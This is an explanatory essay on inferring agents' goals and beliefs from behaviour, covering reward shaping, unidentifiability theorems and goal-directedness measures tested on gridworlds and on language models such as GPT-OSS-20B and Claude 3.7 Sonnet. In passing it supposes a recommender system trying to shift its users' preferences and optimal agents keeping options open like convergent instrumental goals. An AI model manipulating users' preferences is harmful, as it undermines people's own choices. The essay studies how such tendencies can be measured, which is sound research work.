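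If we compare agents by their recorded results instead of asking judges, the ranking can depend on which tests we choose. Suppose we hide cheese many times, and Ann gets it 90% of the time in kitchens and 40% in cellars, while Ben gets it 60% of the time in kitchens and 70% in cellars. If three quarters of the tests take place in kitchens, Ann succeeds 77.5% of the time and Ben 62.5%. If three quarters take place in cellars, Ann succeeds 52.5% of the time and Ben 67.5%. Whoever chooses the mixture of tests is expressing a view about which situations are likely or important, just as Clare did when she put the chance of "left" at 60%.

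If Ann did better than Ben in both kinds of room, she would also do better in any mixture of the two. Zoe beats Yan for the same reason, whatever anyone believes about the doors. A comparison doesn't depend on the judge's beliefs when one optimiser does at least as well as the other in every situation considered. Otherwise, anyone who reports a score in bits has to say whose probabilities they used to calculate it.

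## Can behaviour single out one goal?

We could compare Ann with Ben because we assumed that both wanted the cheese. Someone who only watched them open doors would have to infer what they wanted. A goal is identifiable if no other goal fits the available evidence equally well. Several results show that behaviour alone is not enough to identify a goal, even if we know an agent's entire policy and can predict everything it will do.

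### Goals that fit any behaviour

Imagine a robot that twitches by following a long list of random movements. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that even a robot like this maximises expected utility if we choose the right utility function. We give each possible history *h* the utility

U(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one that the robot's policy specifies, and 0 otherwise.

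The robot always gets a utility of 1, and no other policy could do better. The same construction works for any policy. (Giving one point for each correct twitch would not quite work, because the robot might then gain by making one wrong movement that kept it running for longer.)

Shah argued that an agent can maximise expected utility without pursuing goals in the world. A very capable AI should not have inconsistent preferences that others can exploit, so it should behave as if it were maximising expected utility. Some people concluded that such an AI must pursue goals in the world, perhaps dangerous ones. But the twitching robot also maximises expected utility, and nobody can exploit it, since it will never pay for anything.

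We could exclude the robot's utility function by requiring utility to depend only on a history's final state. The theory would then rule out some behaviour again, because no such utility function can explain why an agent that values money would pay for circular trades. However, the requirement also excludes some ordinary goals, such as winning a race without cheating.

Another reply is that training makes such utility functions unlikely. A training process that rewards results will weed out agents that go round in circles, whatever preferences about histories we could attribute to them. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She thinks coherence arguments do imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. These replies may be right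 about the AI systems people will build. But the reply about training relies on knowing how an agent came about, so it doesn't show that we could find the goal from behaviour alone.

An observer who penalises long descriptions can reject the robot's utility function, because stating it requires listing every twitch. But some goals that fit any behaviour are very short. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward at each step and learns to maximise the total, usually with later rewards discounted. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from the agent's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include constant rewards, because every policy is optimal when every state gives the same reward.

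According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), early algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour looked for a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes constant rewards. But a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and −1 for anything else also gives a wide margin, so someone still has to decide which rewards to consider.

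### Different rewards, same best policy

Suppose a mouse moves between a hall, a kitchen and a cellar, and must pass through the hall to get from the kitchen to the cellar. It gets a reward of 4 whenever it enters the kitchen and nothing for any other move. Each reward counts for half as much as it would have one move earlier, so the discount factor γ is 0.5. Starting from the hall, the best policy is to go back and forth between the hall and the kitchen.

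Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), showed how to change the rewards without changing the best policy. We give each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), called its potential. In the notation of the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, we then add the following to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

This is called reward shaping. Let the potential be 12 in the cellar and 0 in the other two rooms.

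| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to cellar | 0 | 0.5 × 12 − 0 = 6 | 6 |
| Cellar to hall | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 12 = −12 | −12 |

The mouse now gets 6 for entering the cellar, which is more than it gets for entering the kitchen. But it loses 12 when it leaves the cellar, and that loss counts for half because it comes one move later. So a round trip to the cellar is worth 6 − 6 = 0, as before, and a round trip to the kitchen is still worth 4.

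The same cancellation happens for any potential and any route. Each visit to a state adds its discounted potential on arrival and subtracts the same amount on departure. Only the starting state's potential is left, so the total for every history changes by −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. As a utility function over whole histories, the shaped reward is therefore the original one plus a constant. The two reward functions represent the same goal, with its utility spread differently over time.

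Ng and his co-authors also proved that shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes to a reward that leave the best behaviour the same in every environment. In a particular environment, many other changes also leave it the same. For example, we could raise the original reward for entering the cellar from 0 to 3, and the mouse would still prefer the kitchen. This is a real change in what the mouse wants, but we couldn't detect it from anything the mouse does in these three rooms.

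### Goals and beliefs

So far we have assumed that the observer knows what the agent believes. Suppose there is cheese on one side of a junction, and the mouse turns right. It may want cheese and think the cheese is probably on the right, or it may want to avoid cheese and think the cheese is probably on the left.

Let *v* be the value of finding the cheese and *p* the mouse's probability that it is on the right. The expected advantage of turning right is

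*vp* − *v*(1 − *p*) = *v*(2*p* − 1).

The advantage is 0.6 both when *v* is 1 and *p* is 80% and when *v* is −1 and *p* is 20%. The mouse would push equally hard against a door on the right in both cases, so measuring how hard it will push wouldn't tell us which case we were seeing. Nor could we tell a strong desire from a confident belief, because a *v* of 3 and a *p* of 60% also give 0.6.

Leonard Savage's decision theory seems to solve this problem by inferring probabilities and utilities together. In his theory, an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. If someone's preferences among all such acts satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities represents them, along with a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The theory can distinguish the two mice because it also uses preferences that a mouse's choice at the junction doesn't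 reveal, such as whether it prefers getting cheese on both sides to getting it on neither.

Even with all these preferences, the probabilities are unique only under a further assumption. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage implicitly assumes that an act with the same consequence in every state has the same utility in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, add that the probabilities depend on what we count as the same consequence, and that there may be several reasonable choices.

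For example, suppose Ruth is indifferent between a ticket that pays £20 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £20 if it doesn't. If £20 is equally valuable to her either way, she must think the chance of rain is 50%. But suppose she spends all her spare money on taxis, which cost £20 a ride in the rain and £10 otherwise. The first ticket then pays for one ride and the second for two. If a ride is equally valuable to her in any weather, she must think the chance of rain is two thirds, since 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2. Both accounts fit the same choices between tickets.

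We can multiply the probability of any state by a positive number, divide all the utilities in that state by the same number, and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Every preference stays the same, because expected utilities depend only on probability multiplied by utility. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, gave axioms for a version of Savage's theory in which utilities can vary with events. The probabilities in that representation are not unique, so Karni and Schmeidler needed a separate economic argument for choosing one set.

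A different ambiguity appears in the theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which uses the same averaging formula for desirability as Demski's group. Here people have preferences about which propositions are true, and both probability and desirability apply to propositions. Suppose Ruth has been to a job interview. We can describe her attitudes in two ways:

| | Offer | Second interview | Rejection |
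|---|---|---|---|
| First description: probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First description: desirability | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second description: probability | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second description: desirability | 2/3 | 0 | −2 |

In the first description, she thinks an offer and a rejection are equally likely, and an offer would be as good as a rejection would be bad. In the second, she thinks an offer is three times as likely as a rejection, but a rejection would be three times as bad as an offer would be good. Both descriptions rank every proposition in the same order. For example, the news that she will get either an offer or a rejection has a desirability of 0 in both. In the second description, the offer's probability times its desirability (1/2 × 2/3) cancels out the rejection's (1/6 × −2).

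Such alternatives always exist in this theory unless desirability is unlimited in both directions. They preserve the order of preference, so the mouse that wants cheese still wants it. But they show that someone's preferences about everything, including things they can't choose, may not determine how likely they think anything is.

### Goals and competence

An agent can also fail to do what would best serve its goal by its own beliefs. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a terrible player who wants to win or a brilliant player who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem by dividing an agent into a reward function R and a planner *p*. The planner is a rule that takes a reward function and produces a policy, so it contains all the agent's rationality, mistakes and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if

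*p*(R) = π.

They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line: for any policy, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward. In Ruth's case, the following pairs all lead to the same behaviour:

- She cares about nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever she cares about.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and she always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.
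- At every moment she wants to avoid doing exactly what she is doing, and she always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- She wants to miss her train, and she is as bad at missing trains as we thought she was good at catching them.

If we then try to help Ruth, we could do great harm. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy for the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the helper follows, there is some reward for which the regret is at least half the maximum possible. Since every reward is compatible with Ruth's behaviour, watching her doesn't rule out that this reward is hers.

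Simplicity gives us little reason to choose among the first three pairs in the list, because all three are close to the shortest possible length. Suppose the shortest complete description of Ruth's policy takes a million bits. We can calculate the policy from any compatible pair by running the planner on the reward, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than that. The first pair needs only the million-bit description and a short instruction to ignore the reward, and the second and third are almost as easy to construct.

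The last pair in the list comes from reversing both the reward and the planner. This adds a few bits at most, since it only takes two minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore gives us almost no reason to think that Ruth wants to catch her train and not to miss it. (In principle, someone could design a programming language in which the correct pair has a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by considering only languages in which operations such as reversing a reward have short programs.)

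Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows a simplicity prior to favour the correct pair more strongly than this over the first three pairs. If the instruction to ignore the reward takes 20 bits, those pairs may be 20 bits longer than the correct one, and the prior would then favour the correct one by a million to one. But this is possible only if the correct pair is among the shortest. They conjecture that it isn't, because it has to contain information about which parts of someone's behaviour are mistakes.

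They have some evidence for this, though no proof. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of those people would have to separate this effect from what they really thought the goods were worth, and do the same for every other bias. People also disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. So even a complete record of a person's behaviour may not be enough to choose between reasonable accounts.

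Yet people constantly judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. The methods of Orseau and colleagues and of Kosoy also rely on such an assumption. They favour goals that the agent's behaviour serves well, which excludes the pairs in which an agent acts against its own goal. This is usually sensible, but it gives the wrong answer for the chess player who wants to win and always loses.

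### Adding evidence and assumptions

If we assume that the agent chooses optimally and has accurate beliefs, observing it in different environments can remove much of the ambiguity. Suppose we add an attic to the mouse's three rooms. The mouse can either enter the attic or take a hatch that leads to the kitchen with probability *q* and to the cellar otherwise. If the kitchen is worth 4 and the cellar 0, and the mouse switches to the hatch when *q* passes 25%, the attic must be worth 1.

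Armstrong and Mindermann credit Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh with the general result that observing optimal behaviour in a class of environments that includes all possible dynamics determines the rewards, except for the choice of zero and unit. The result requires some restriction on the rewards, such as letting them depend only on which room the mouse is in. Without a restriction, behaviour can't rule out shaping, because the added rewards cancel in any environment.

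Observing an agent in more environments doesn't settle whether it is competent. An agent that always makes the worst choice for the reverse of a goal behaves the same in every environment as one that always makes the best choice for the goal itself. Some restriction on the planner is therefore necessary, and the practical question is how strict it should be.

A common restriction is to treat people as noisily rational, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This assumption goes wrong when mistakes are systematic. Suppose Tom values a dinner at home at 10 and a bag of chips at 6, but divides the value of anything by one plus the number of quarter-hours he has to wait for it. An hour before he passes the chip shop, the dinner is worth 10/6, or 1.67, and the chips 6/5, or 1.2, so he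 plans to eat at home. At the shop, the chips are worth 6 and the dinner, still a quarter of an hour away, is worth 5, so he buys the chips.

A noisily rational person with Tom's values would buy the chips about 1.8% of the time. The probability of buying them five evenings in a row would be about two in a billion, so an observer who assumed noisy rationality would conclude that Tom prefers chips to dinner. If Tom then started taking a longer way home to avoid the shop, the observer would be unable to explain why.

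Owain Evans and colleagues built models that can recognise this kind of pattern. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they used Bayesian inference to find an agent's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and discounting like Tom's. One of their papers also deals with agents who are ignorant of relevant facts. The approach works to the extent that the list of possible biases and false beliefs includes the real ones. Other researchers have tried learning the planner from data, starting from noisy rationality and adjusting it to fit someone's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this promising, but the starting point is still a normative assumption.

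One can also accept some ambiguity and ask whether it matters. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between histories, and which differences between reward functions are irrelevant to various uses. Together, these results let us check whether the ambiguity left by a source of data is a problem for a particular application.

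Whether we can use the original and shaped rewards for the three rooms interchangeably depends on the application. Either reward gives the best policy for the original mouse, but they give different policies if we train a more impatient mouse, with a discount factor of 0.1. This mouse should still go to the kitchen under the original reward, where the kitchen is worth 4. A trip to the cellar is now worth 6 − 1.2 = 4.8 under the shaped reward, so the mouse should go there instead. The potential no longer cancels because we calculated the shaping for a different discount factor.

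Skalse and colleagues also use their framework to explain why combining sources of data can help. Each source leaves a set of possible rewards, and combining them leaves only the rewards that are in every set. Many can still remain, but that may be enough if they all lead to the same answer to the question we care about.

### Predicting behaviour without knowing the beliefs

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, take this approach to unknown beliefs. They ask what an AI system will do in a new situation if we know only how it behaved in an old one and what resulted. They assume that the system maximises expected utility according to some model of cause and effect, that we can observe this utility, and that the model correctly predicts the results of the system's actions in the old situation. They call the last assumption grounding.

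In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, though neither we nor the AI can tell them apart. Types 1 and 4 have blood pressure at level 1, and the others are at level 0. The AI is then used for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The table shows which treatments lead to recovery in the old situation, and in the new one under each of two possible models.

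| Type | Old blood pressure | Old situation | New situation, first model | New situation, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | Level 0 | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | Level 0 | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Level 1 | Either | Either | Either |
| 5 | Level 0 | Neither | B only | A only |

Both models fit all the data from the old situation, where treatment B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%. In the new situation, the first model predicts that B will work for 80% and A for 20%, so an AI with this model will choose B. The second predicts 40% for B and 80% for A, so an AI with that model will choose A. Both AIs have the same goal and have behaved identically until now.

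But the data limit how wrong we can be. Types 1 and 4 already had blood pressure at level 1, so we know what the AI expects for them, and B is better for one of the two. That gives B an advantage of 0.2. The other 60% of patients could move the result by up to 0.6 in either direction, so the AI must believe B's advantage is between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues derive these limits from a general theorem.

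Since this range includes zero, we can't rule out either treatment. But suppose 80% of the original patients had been at level 1, and these patients alone gave B an advantage of 0.3. The remaining 20% could reduce this by at most 0.2, so the AI would have to prefer B, and we could predict its choice without knowing which model it has. The theorem gives an exact condition for when we can exclude an action in this way. If the condition fails, there are always two models that fit the data where the action is best under one but not the other.

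Seeing the AI in several situations narrows the range. But if we know only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, behaviour in the old situation cannot rule out any action. Knowing how common each level is in the new population helps somewhat. If 90% of patients are at level 1 for unknown reasons, the calculated lower limit on B's advantage is −0.55.

The limits also widen if we relax the assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the old situation may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the lower limit on B's advantage under the second drug falls from −0.4 to −0.55. It falls to −0.64 if the AI has its own definition of recovery and we know only that this definition includes at least 90% of real recoveries. If we know nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the one we measured, the limit is −1, the lowest possible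 value, and we can infer nothing from its past behaviour about what it will choose.

Even when we know an agent's utility, we cannot answer some questions about its intentions by observing its behaviour. One common definition counts a decision as fair to someone if they would have done equally well had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that, however an AI behaves, it could believe its decisions are fair in this sense or very unfair. We can observe how people in each group did, but not what the AI thinks would have happened to the same people in the other group.

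### Recovering beliefs from known goals

If we can choose an agent's goals, we can learn much more about its beliefs. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that accept instructions such as "reach this state, then that one". They prove that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of long instructions, we can work out from its policy how the environment responds to each action.

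The method gives the agent a choice between two goals that it can't achieve together, and observes which one it pursues. For example, suppose that pressing a button turns a light green 30% of the time, but we don't know this. We tell the agent to press the button 100 times, after first signalling whether it will try for at most *k* green lights or more than *k*. A perfect agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 29 or less, and "at most *k*" when *k* is 30 or more. We can infer from where it switches that the chance of green is about 30%.

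The agent need not be perfect. Suppose that, for every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then the error in our estimate of a probability P is no more than

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a probability of 30% and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 6.5 percentage points for a perfect agent and 9.2 points for one that is only guaranteed to do half as well as possible. If the second agent can handle goals of 10,001 steps, the limit falls to 0.92 points. But if an agent pursues only immediate results, even perfectly, its policy puts no limits on the probabilities. It may show which action is more likely to turn the light green, but not the probability that the action will do so.

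Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents could handle longer goals. The original proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely and agents that don't act at random. The 2026 paper *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* addresses environments that the agent can observe only partly and agents that act at random.

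These results concern what can be inferred about the real environment from an agent's policy. They don't show that the agent plans with a model of that environment, or what it believes. To recover its beliefs, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent would succeed if its beliefs were true, rather than that it succeeds in reality. The same method then works, with the same limit on the error. It requires only the agent's choice for each instruction, whereas Savage's theory requires a complete ranking of all possible acts.

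They describe their result as completing a set of three methods. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model, and their method derives the model from a policy and a goal. All three assume that the agent is reasonably competent. If we could tell the mouse at the junction to find the cheese, and it turned right, we could infer that it thinks the cheese is probably on the right. But if the mouse did the opposite of whatever we asked, this inference would be wrong.

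## What have tests on artificial agents found?

A test of whether an agent pursues a goal should work even if the agent pursues it badly. MacDermott and colleagues designed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) to cover every level of competence, from the best possible to the worst. MEG uses the goal to predict the agent's behaviour, and the score rises as the predictions improve on chance.

### Predicting an agent from its goal

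In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and the cheese is equally likely to be at either end. The mouse can tell which end has the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. To measure how well this behaviour fits the goal of getting cheese, we give the cheese a utility of 1 and the empty end a utility of −1.

The mouse's expected utility could then be anything from −1 to 1. For each level, we find the policy that achieves it with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one. This prediction assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and how successful it is. For example, an expected utility of 0.6 requires finding the cheese 80% of the time. A mouse could do that by finding it every time on the right and 60% of the time on the left, but the most random policy finds it 80% of the time on each side.

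This gives a list of policies, one for each level of success. The goal-directedness of the agent's policy π towards a utility function U is

MEG(π, U) = the maximum over *m* of E[Σ (log₂ *m*(*d* | *s*) − log₂(1/*n*))],

where *m* is a policy on the list, *d* is what the agent does in situation *s*, *n* is the number of options it has there, and the sum covers all its decisions. The expectation uses the agent's actual behaviour. The table shows how well some of the policies predict the mouse.

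| Expected utility of *m* | Predicted chance of going to the cheese | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.15 bits |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.21 bits |
| 1 | 100% | −∞ |

The prediction that the mouse finds the cheese 100% of the time fails completely because the mouse sometimes misses it. The best prediction is 80%, so the mouse's MEG is 0.28 bits, or 0.19 with the natural logarithms that the researchers use. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

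MEG considers every amount of noise, so its score doesn't depend on the units of utility. Assuming a fixed amount would be simpler, but the score would then change with the units. With utilities of 1 and −1, for example, the standard model of a noisily rational agent predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese 88% of the time. If we write the same preference as 2 and −2, the prediction rises to 98%, and a mouse that never misses the cheese looks more goal-directed.

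The best predictor on the list is always the one that does exactly as well as the agent. The mouse that always finds cheese on the right and finds it 60% of the time on the left therefore also scores 0.28 bits. Someone who knew the mouse's habits could predict its choices 0.51 bits better than chance, but the difference comes from a bias to the right that has nothing to do with cheese. When we know the goal, MEG is close to Garrabrant's measure of optimisation power. MEG is then the smallest departure from random choice that would do as well as the agent.

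A mouse that finds the cheese only 20% of the time also scores 0.28 bits, because it avoids cheese as reliably as the original mouse finds it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give such an agent a negative score. The score also adds up over decisions. The original mouse would score 2.8 bits in ten separate trials, more than a perfect mouse would in one, so we can't compare scores from tasks of different lengths without accounting for length.

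### When nobody knows the goal

If we don't know the goal, we can calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest score. For instance, we might suspect that a recommender system is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. To define the class, we choose some variables and allow any utility function that depends on them. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can only want it, want to avoid it or not care. As before, wanting and avoiding get the same score.

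A high MEG score shows that some utility function in the class predicts the agent much better than chance, but not that the agent represents this goal or that no better explanation exists. For example, a toy mouse that always rolls to the right scores 0 when the goal tested is cheese. If the class includes utility functions that depend on where the mouse ends up, it scores one bit, because the goal of being on the right predicts its behaviour perfectly. The rule "it always rolls right" predicts it just as well. MEG compares goals only with random choice, whereas *Agents and Devices* also compares them with mechanical rules.

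In the extreme case, every deterministic agent gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing variables that exclude the agent's own actions, and they add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. But excluding the actions doesn't help if they can be inferred from the remaining variables, as they can from the toy's final position. MacDermott and colleagues also mention an alternative, used by Kosoy, which is to penalise complicated utility functions.

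A low score isn't conclusive either, because the agent may care about something that nobody thought to include in the analysis. However, MEG does rule out one kind of false positive, in which the outcome would have happened whatever the agent did. For example, a cock that crows every dawn scores zero for making the sun rise.

### Means that look like ends

Suppose Ruth is trying to catch a train to a concert. She has a 90% chance of hearing the concert if she catches the train and a 20% chance if she misses it. Her choice of road affects her chance of hearing the concert only by affecting whether she catches the train, so once we know whether she caught it, knowing which road she took doesn't help us predict whether she hears the concert.

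MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases an agent must score at least as highly for the earlier result as for the later one. Let *s* be the earlier result and *t* the later one. For any utility function over later results, we can define one over earlier results:

U(*s*) = Σ P(*t* | *s*) × U(*t*), summed over *t*.

If hearing the concert is worth 1 to Ruth and missing it 0, then catching the train is worth 0.9 and missing it 0.2. Every policy then has the same expected utility whether we calculate it from the concert or from the train. Any prediction we could derive from the goal of hearing the concert, we could therefore also derive from the goal of catching the train, so the best prediction from the train is at least as good as the best from the concert.

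They call the earlier result a pseudo-terminal goal, because the agent behaves as if it wanted that result for its own sake. This means we don't have to wait years to detect an agent with long-term goals, since an agent that is goal-directed towards the state of the world next week must also be goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow. But it also means we can't tell from a high score whether an agent wants a thing for itself or as a means to something else, as with Yudkowsky's alien cables.

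The theorem doesn't apply if the agent wants the earlier result only in some circumstances. Suppose there is a concert on half of all days, and Ruth catches the train on those days and stays at home on the others. She scores 1 bit for having the evening she wants and 0 for catching the train, because a goal that depends only on the train can't predict which days she will take it.

### Experiments on a cliff

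The researchers tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row. It gets a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes it up one square. They calculated MEG both for this reward and for the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

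One experiment made good policies worse by replacing some of their moves with random ones. With 10% random moves, the policy scored 2.4 for the real reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. With 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90% both were below 0.1. These scores and those in the table use natural logarithms.

Goal-directedness fell as expected, but the real reward predicted the agent's behaviour far less well than another utility function did. This is probably because MEG models agents as more likely to avoid serious mistakes than minor ones. These agents were just as likely to move randomly beside the cliff as in the open, so the real reward doesn't fit their behaviour well.

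Another experiment used the best policy for each of four rewards, with a goal region that extended over one, two, three or four squares.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the real reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

According to MacDermott and colleagues, larger regions score lower because more policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of optimisation. The exception is a slight rise from three squares to four. The scores for the best utility function stay high because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares. A goal that includes only those squares is harder to achieve by accident, so it scores higher. In the first row, the best utility function found scores lower than the real reward because the network's search doesn't always find the best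 one.

With four squares, someone who chose the highest-scoring goal would choose one that is too narrow. The narrow goal gives better predictions as long as nothing changes, but its predictions might fail if something blocked the nearest squares. The measure detected optimisation but misidentified the goal, in an environment where the experimenters had written the reward.

A record of past behaviour isn't enough to calculate MEG, because we have to be able to try out different policies in the environment. The calculation may also be infeasible for large systems. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in the first move and so spend their time in different places.

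### Policies that suit many goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed a measure that doesn't look for a particular goal. They compare two ways of producing a policy. We can pick a policy completely at random, or we can pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is

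G(π) = P(π | random reward) ÷ P(π | random policy).

A simple example is a mouse that has only a kitchen and a cellar, and at each step can stay where it is or move to the other room. It has four policies: settle in the kitchen, settle in the cellar, always stay put and always switch. Choosing a policy at random gives each a probability of 1/4. If the rooms' rewards are chosen at random instead, the best policy is to settle in the room with the higher reward. The two policies that settle in one room then have a probability of 1/2 each and a G of 2, while the other two have a G of 0.

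We can't count policies this way in a large environment, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which of the two methods produced a policy. If both methods are equally common, and the classifier gives a probability *c* that the policy came from a reward, then G is *c* ÷ (1 − *c*). For settling in the kitchen, *c* is 2/3, so G is again 2. They also consider sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most states. A sparse reward takes less information to specify, so sparsity is a rough substitute for the simplicity that Kosoy measures by program length. Pursuing a sparse reward also often requires looking further ahead.

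One test used 10,000 random environments with 10 states and 4 actions, in which an agent could always stay where it was. Half of the policies were optimal for some reward and half were random. How often a policy stayed put was the best clue to whether it was optimal, followed by how many other states it could reach directly from those it passed through. Optimal policies tended to stay put less and keep more options open, like agents with convergent instrumental goals.

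This difference depends on the environment. When the results of actions were random rather than predictable, the optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards were almost all different, and the most common one appeared at most three times. If nearly every policy is about equally likely to be optimal for some reward, G is close to 1 for all of them and provides no information. The classifiers also had trouble distinguishing policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary ones.

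A larger test used Taxi, a simulated task of picking up and dropping off passengers. The classifiers learned to tell policies trained on sparse rewards from the others. But when the researchers changed 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, its rating for goal-directedness barely changed. Xu and Rivera describe the Taxi results as inconclusive. A taxi stuck in loops is a very clear case of not pursuing a goal, so this failure seems to count heavily against the classifiers, though perhaps not against the definition.

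They also tried the idea on a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They trained copies of it on maths problems, with feedback on one random token (a word or part of a word) in each answer, ten tokens or all of them. A classifier using the models' internal activations could rank the three groups by how many tokens had received feedback, even for copies trained on a different set of problems. But this identifies a training method, and the experiment neither gave the model a goal nor inferred one. An agent with a sparse reward has to plan how to reach it, whereas a model with feedback on one token just gets less feedback.

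### Success and effort in language models

Testing a language model is easier when its instructions state the goal. Arghal and colleagues told GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, to reach a square in a grid, showed it the whole map as text, and compared each move with the best available move. The model's accuracy fell as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a simple habit such as preferring to go right.

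When the model needed a key to open a door on its route, it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it took the key 67% of the time.

The model may have made these moves because it wanted keys as well as the goal square, or because it believed it would need the key. This is the same ambiguity between goals and beliefs as before. To study what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Some of the model's mistakes may therefore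 come from an inaccurate map, as the delivery drone's did.

Accuracy measures success, and a model can fail because it lacks ability or because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to isolate effort by comparing a model's result with what it could have achieved:

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result given its abilities − random result).

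Suppose random choices would build a tower 15 cm high on average, and two models each build one of 16 cm. Although the towers are equally tall, the first model scores 0.5 because its abilities would have allowed 17 cm, while the second scores 1 because 16 cm was the best it could manage.

The tests used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one test, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%, so a careful builder would average several readings. To estimate each model's ability, the researchers separately asked it to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would have built if it had measured every block that accurately. Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height,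 or to build its chosen towers despite random slips and distracting passages from Wikipedia.

Tests in March and April 2025 covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every model took more measurements when measuring was the whole task than when it was part of a larger one. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but didn't. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their results were consistent with full goal-directedness.

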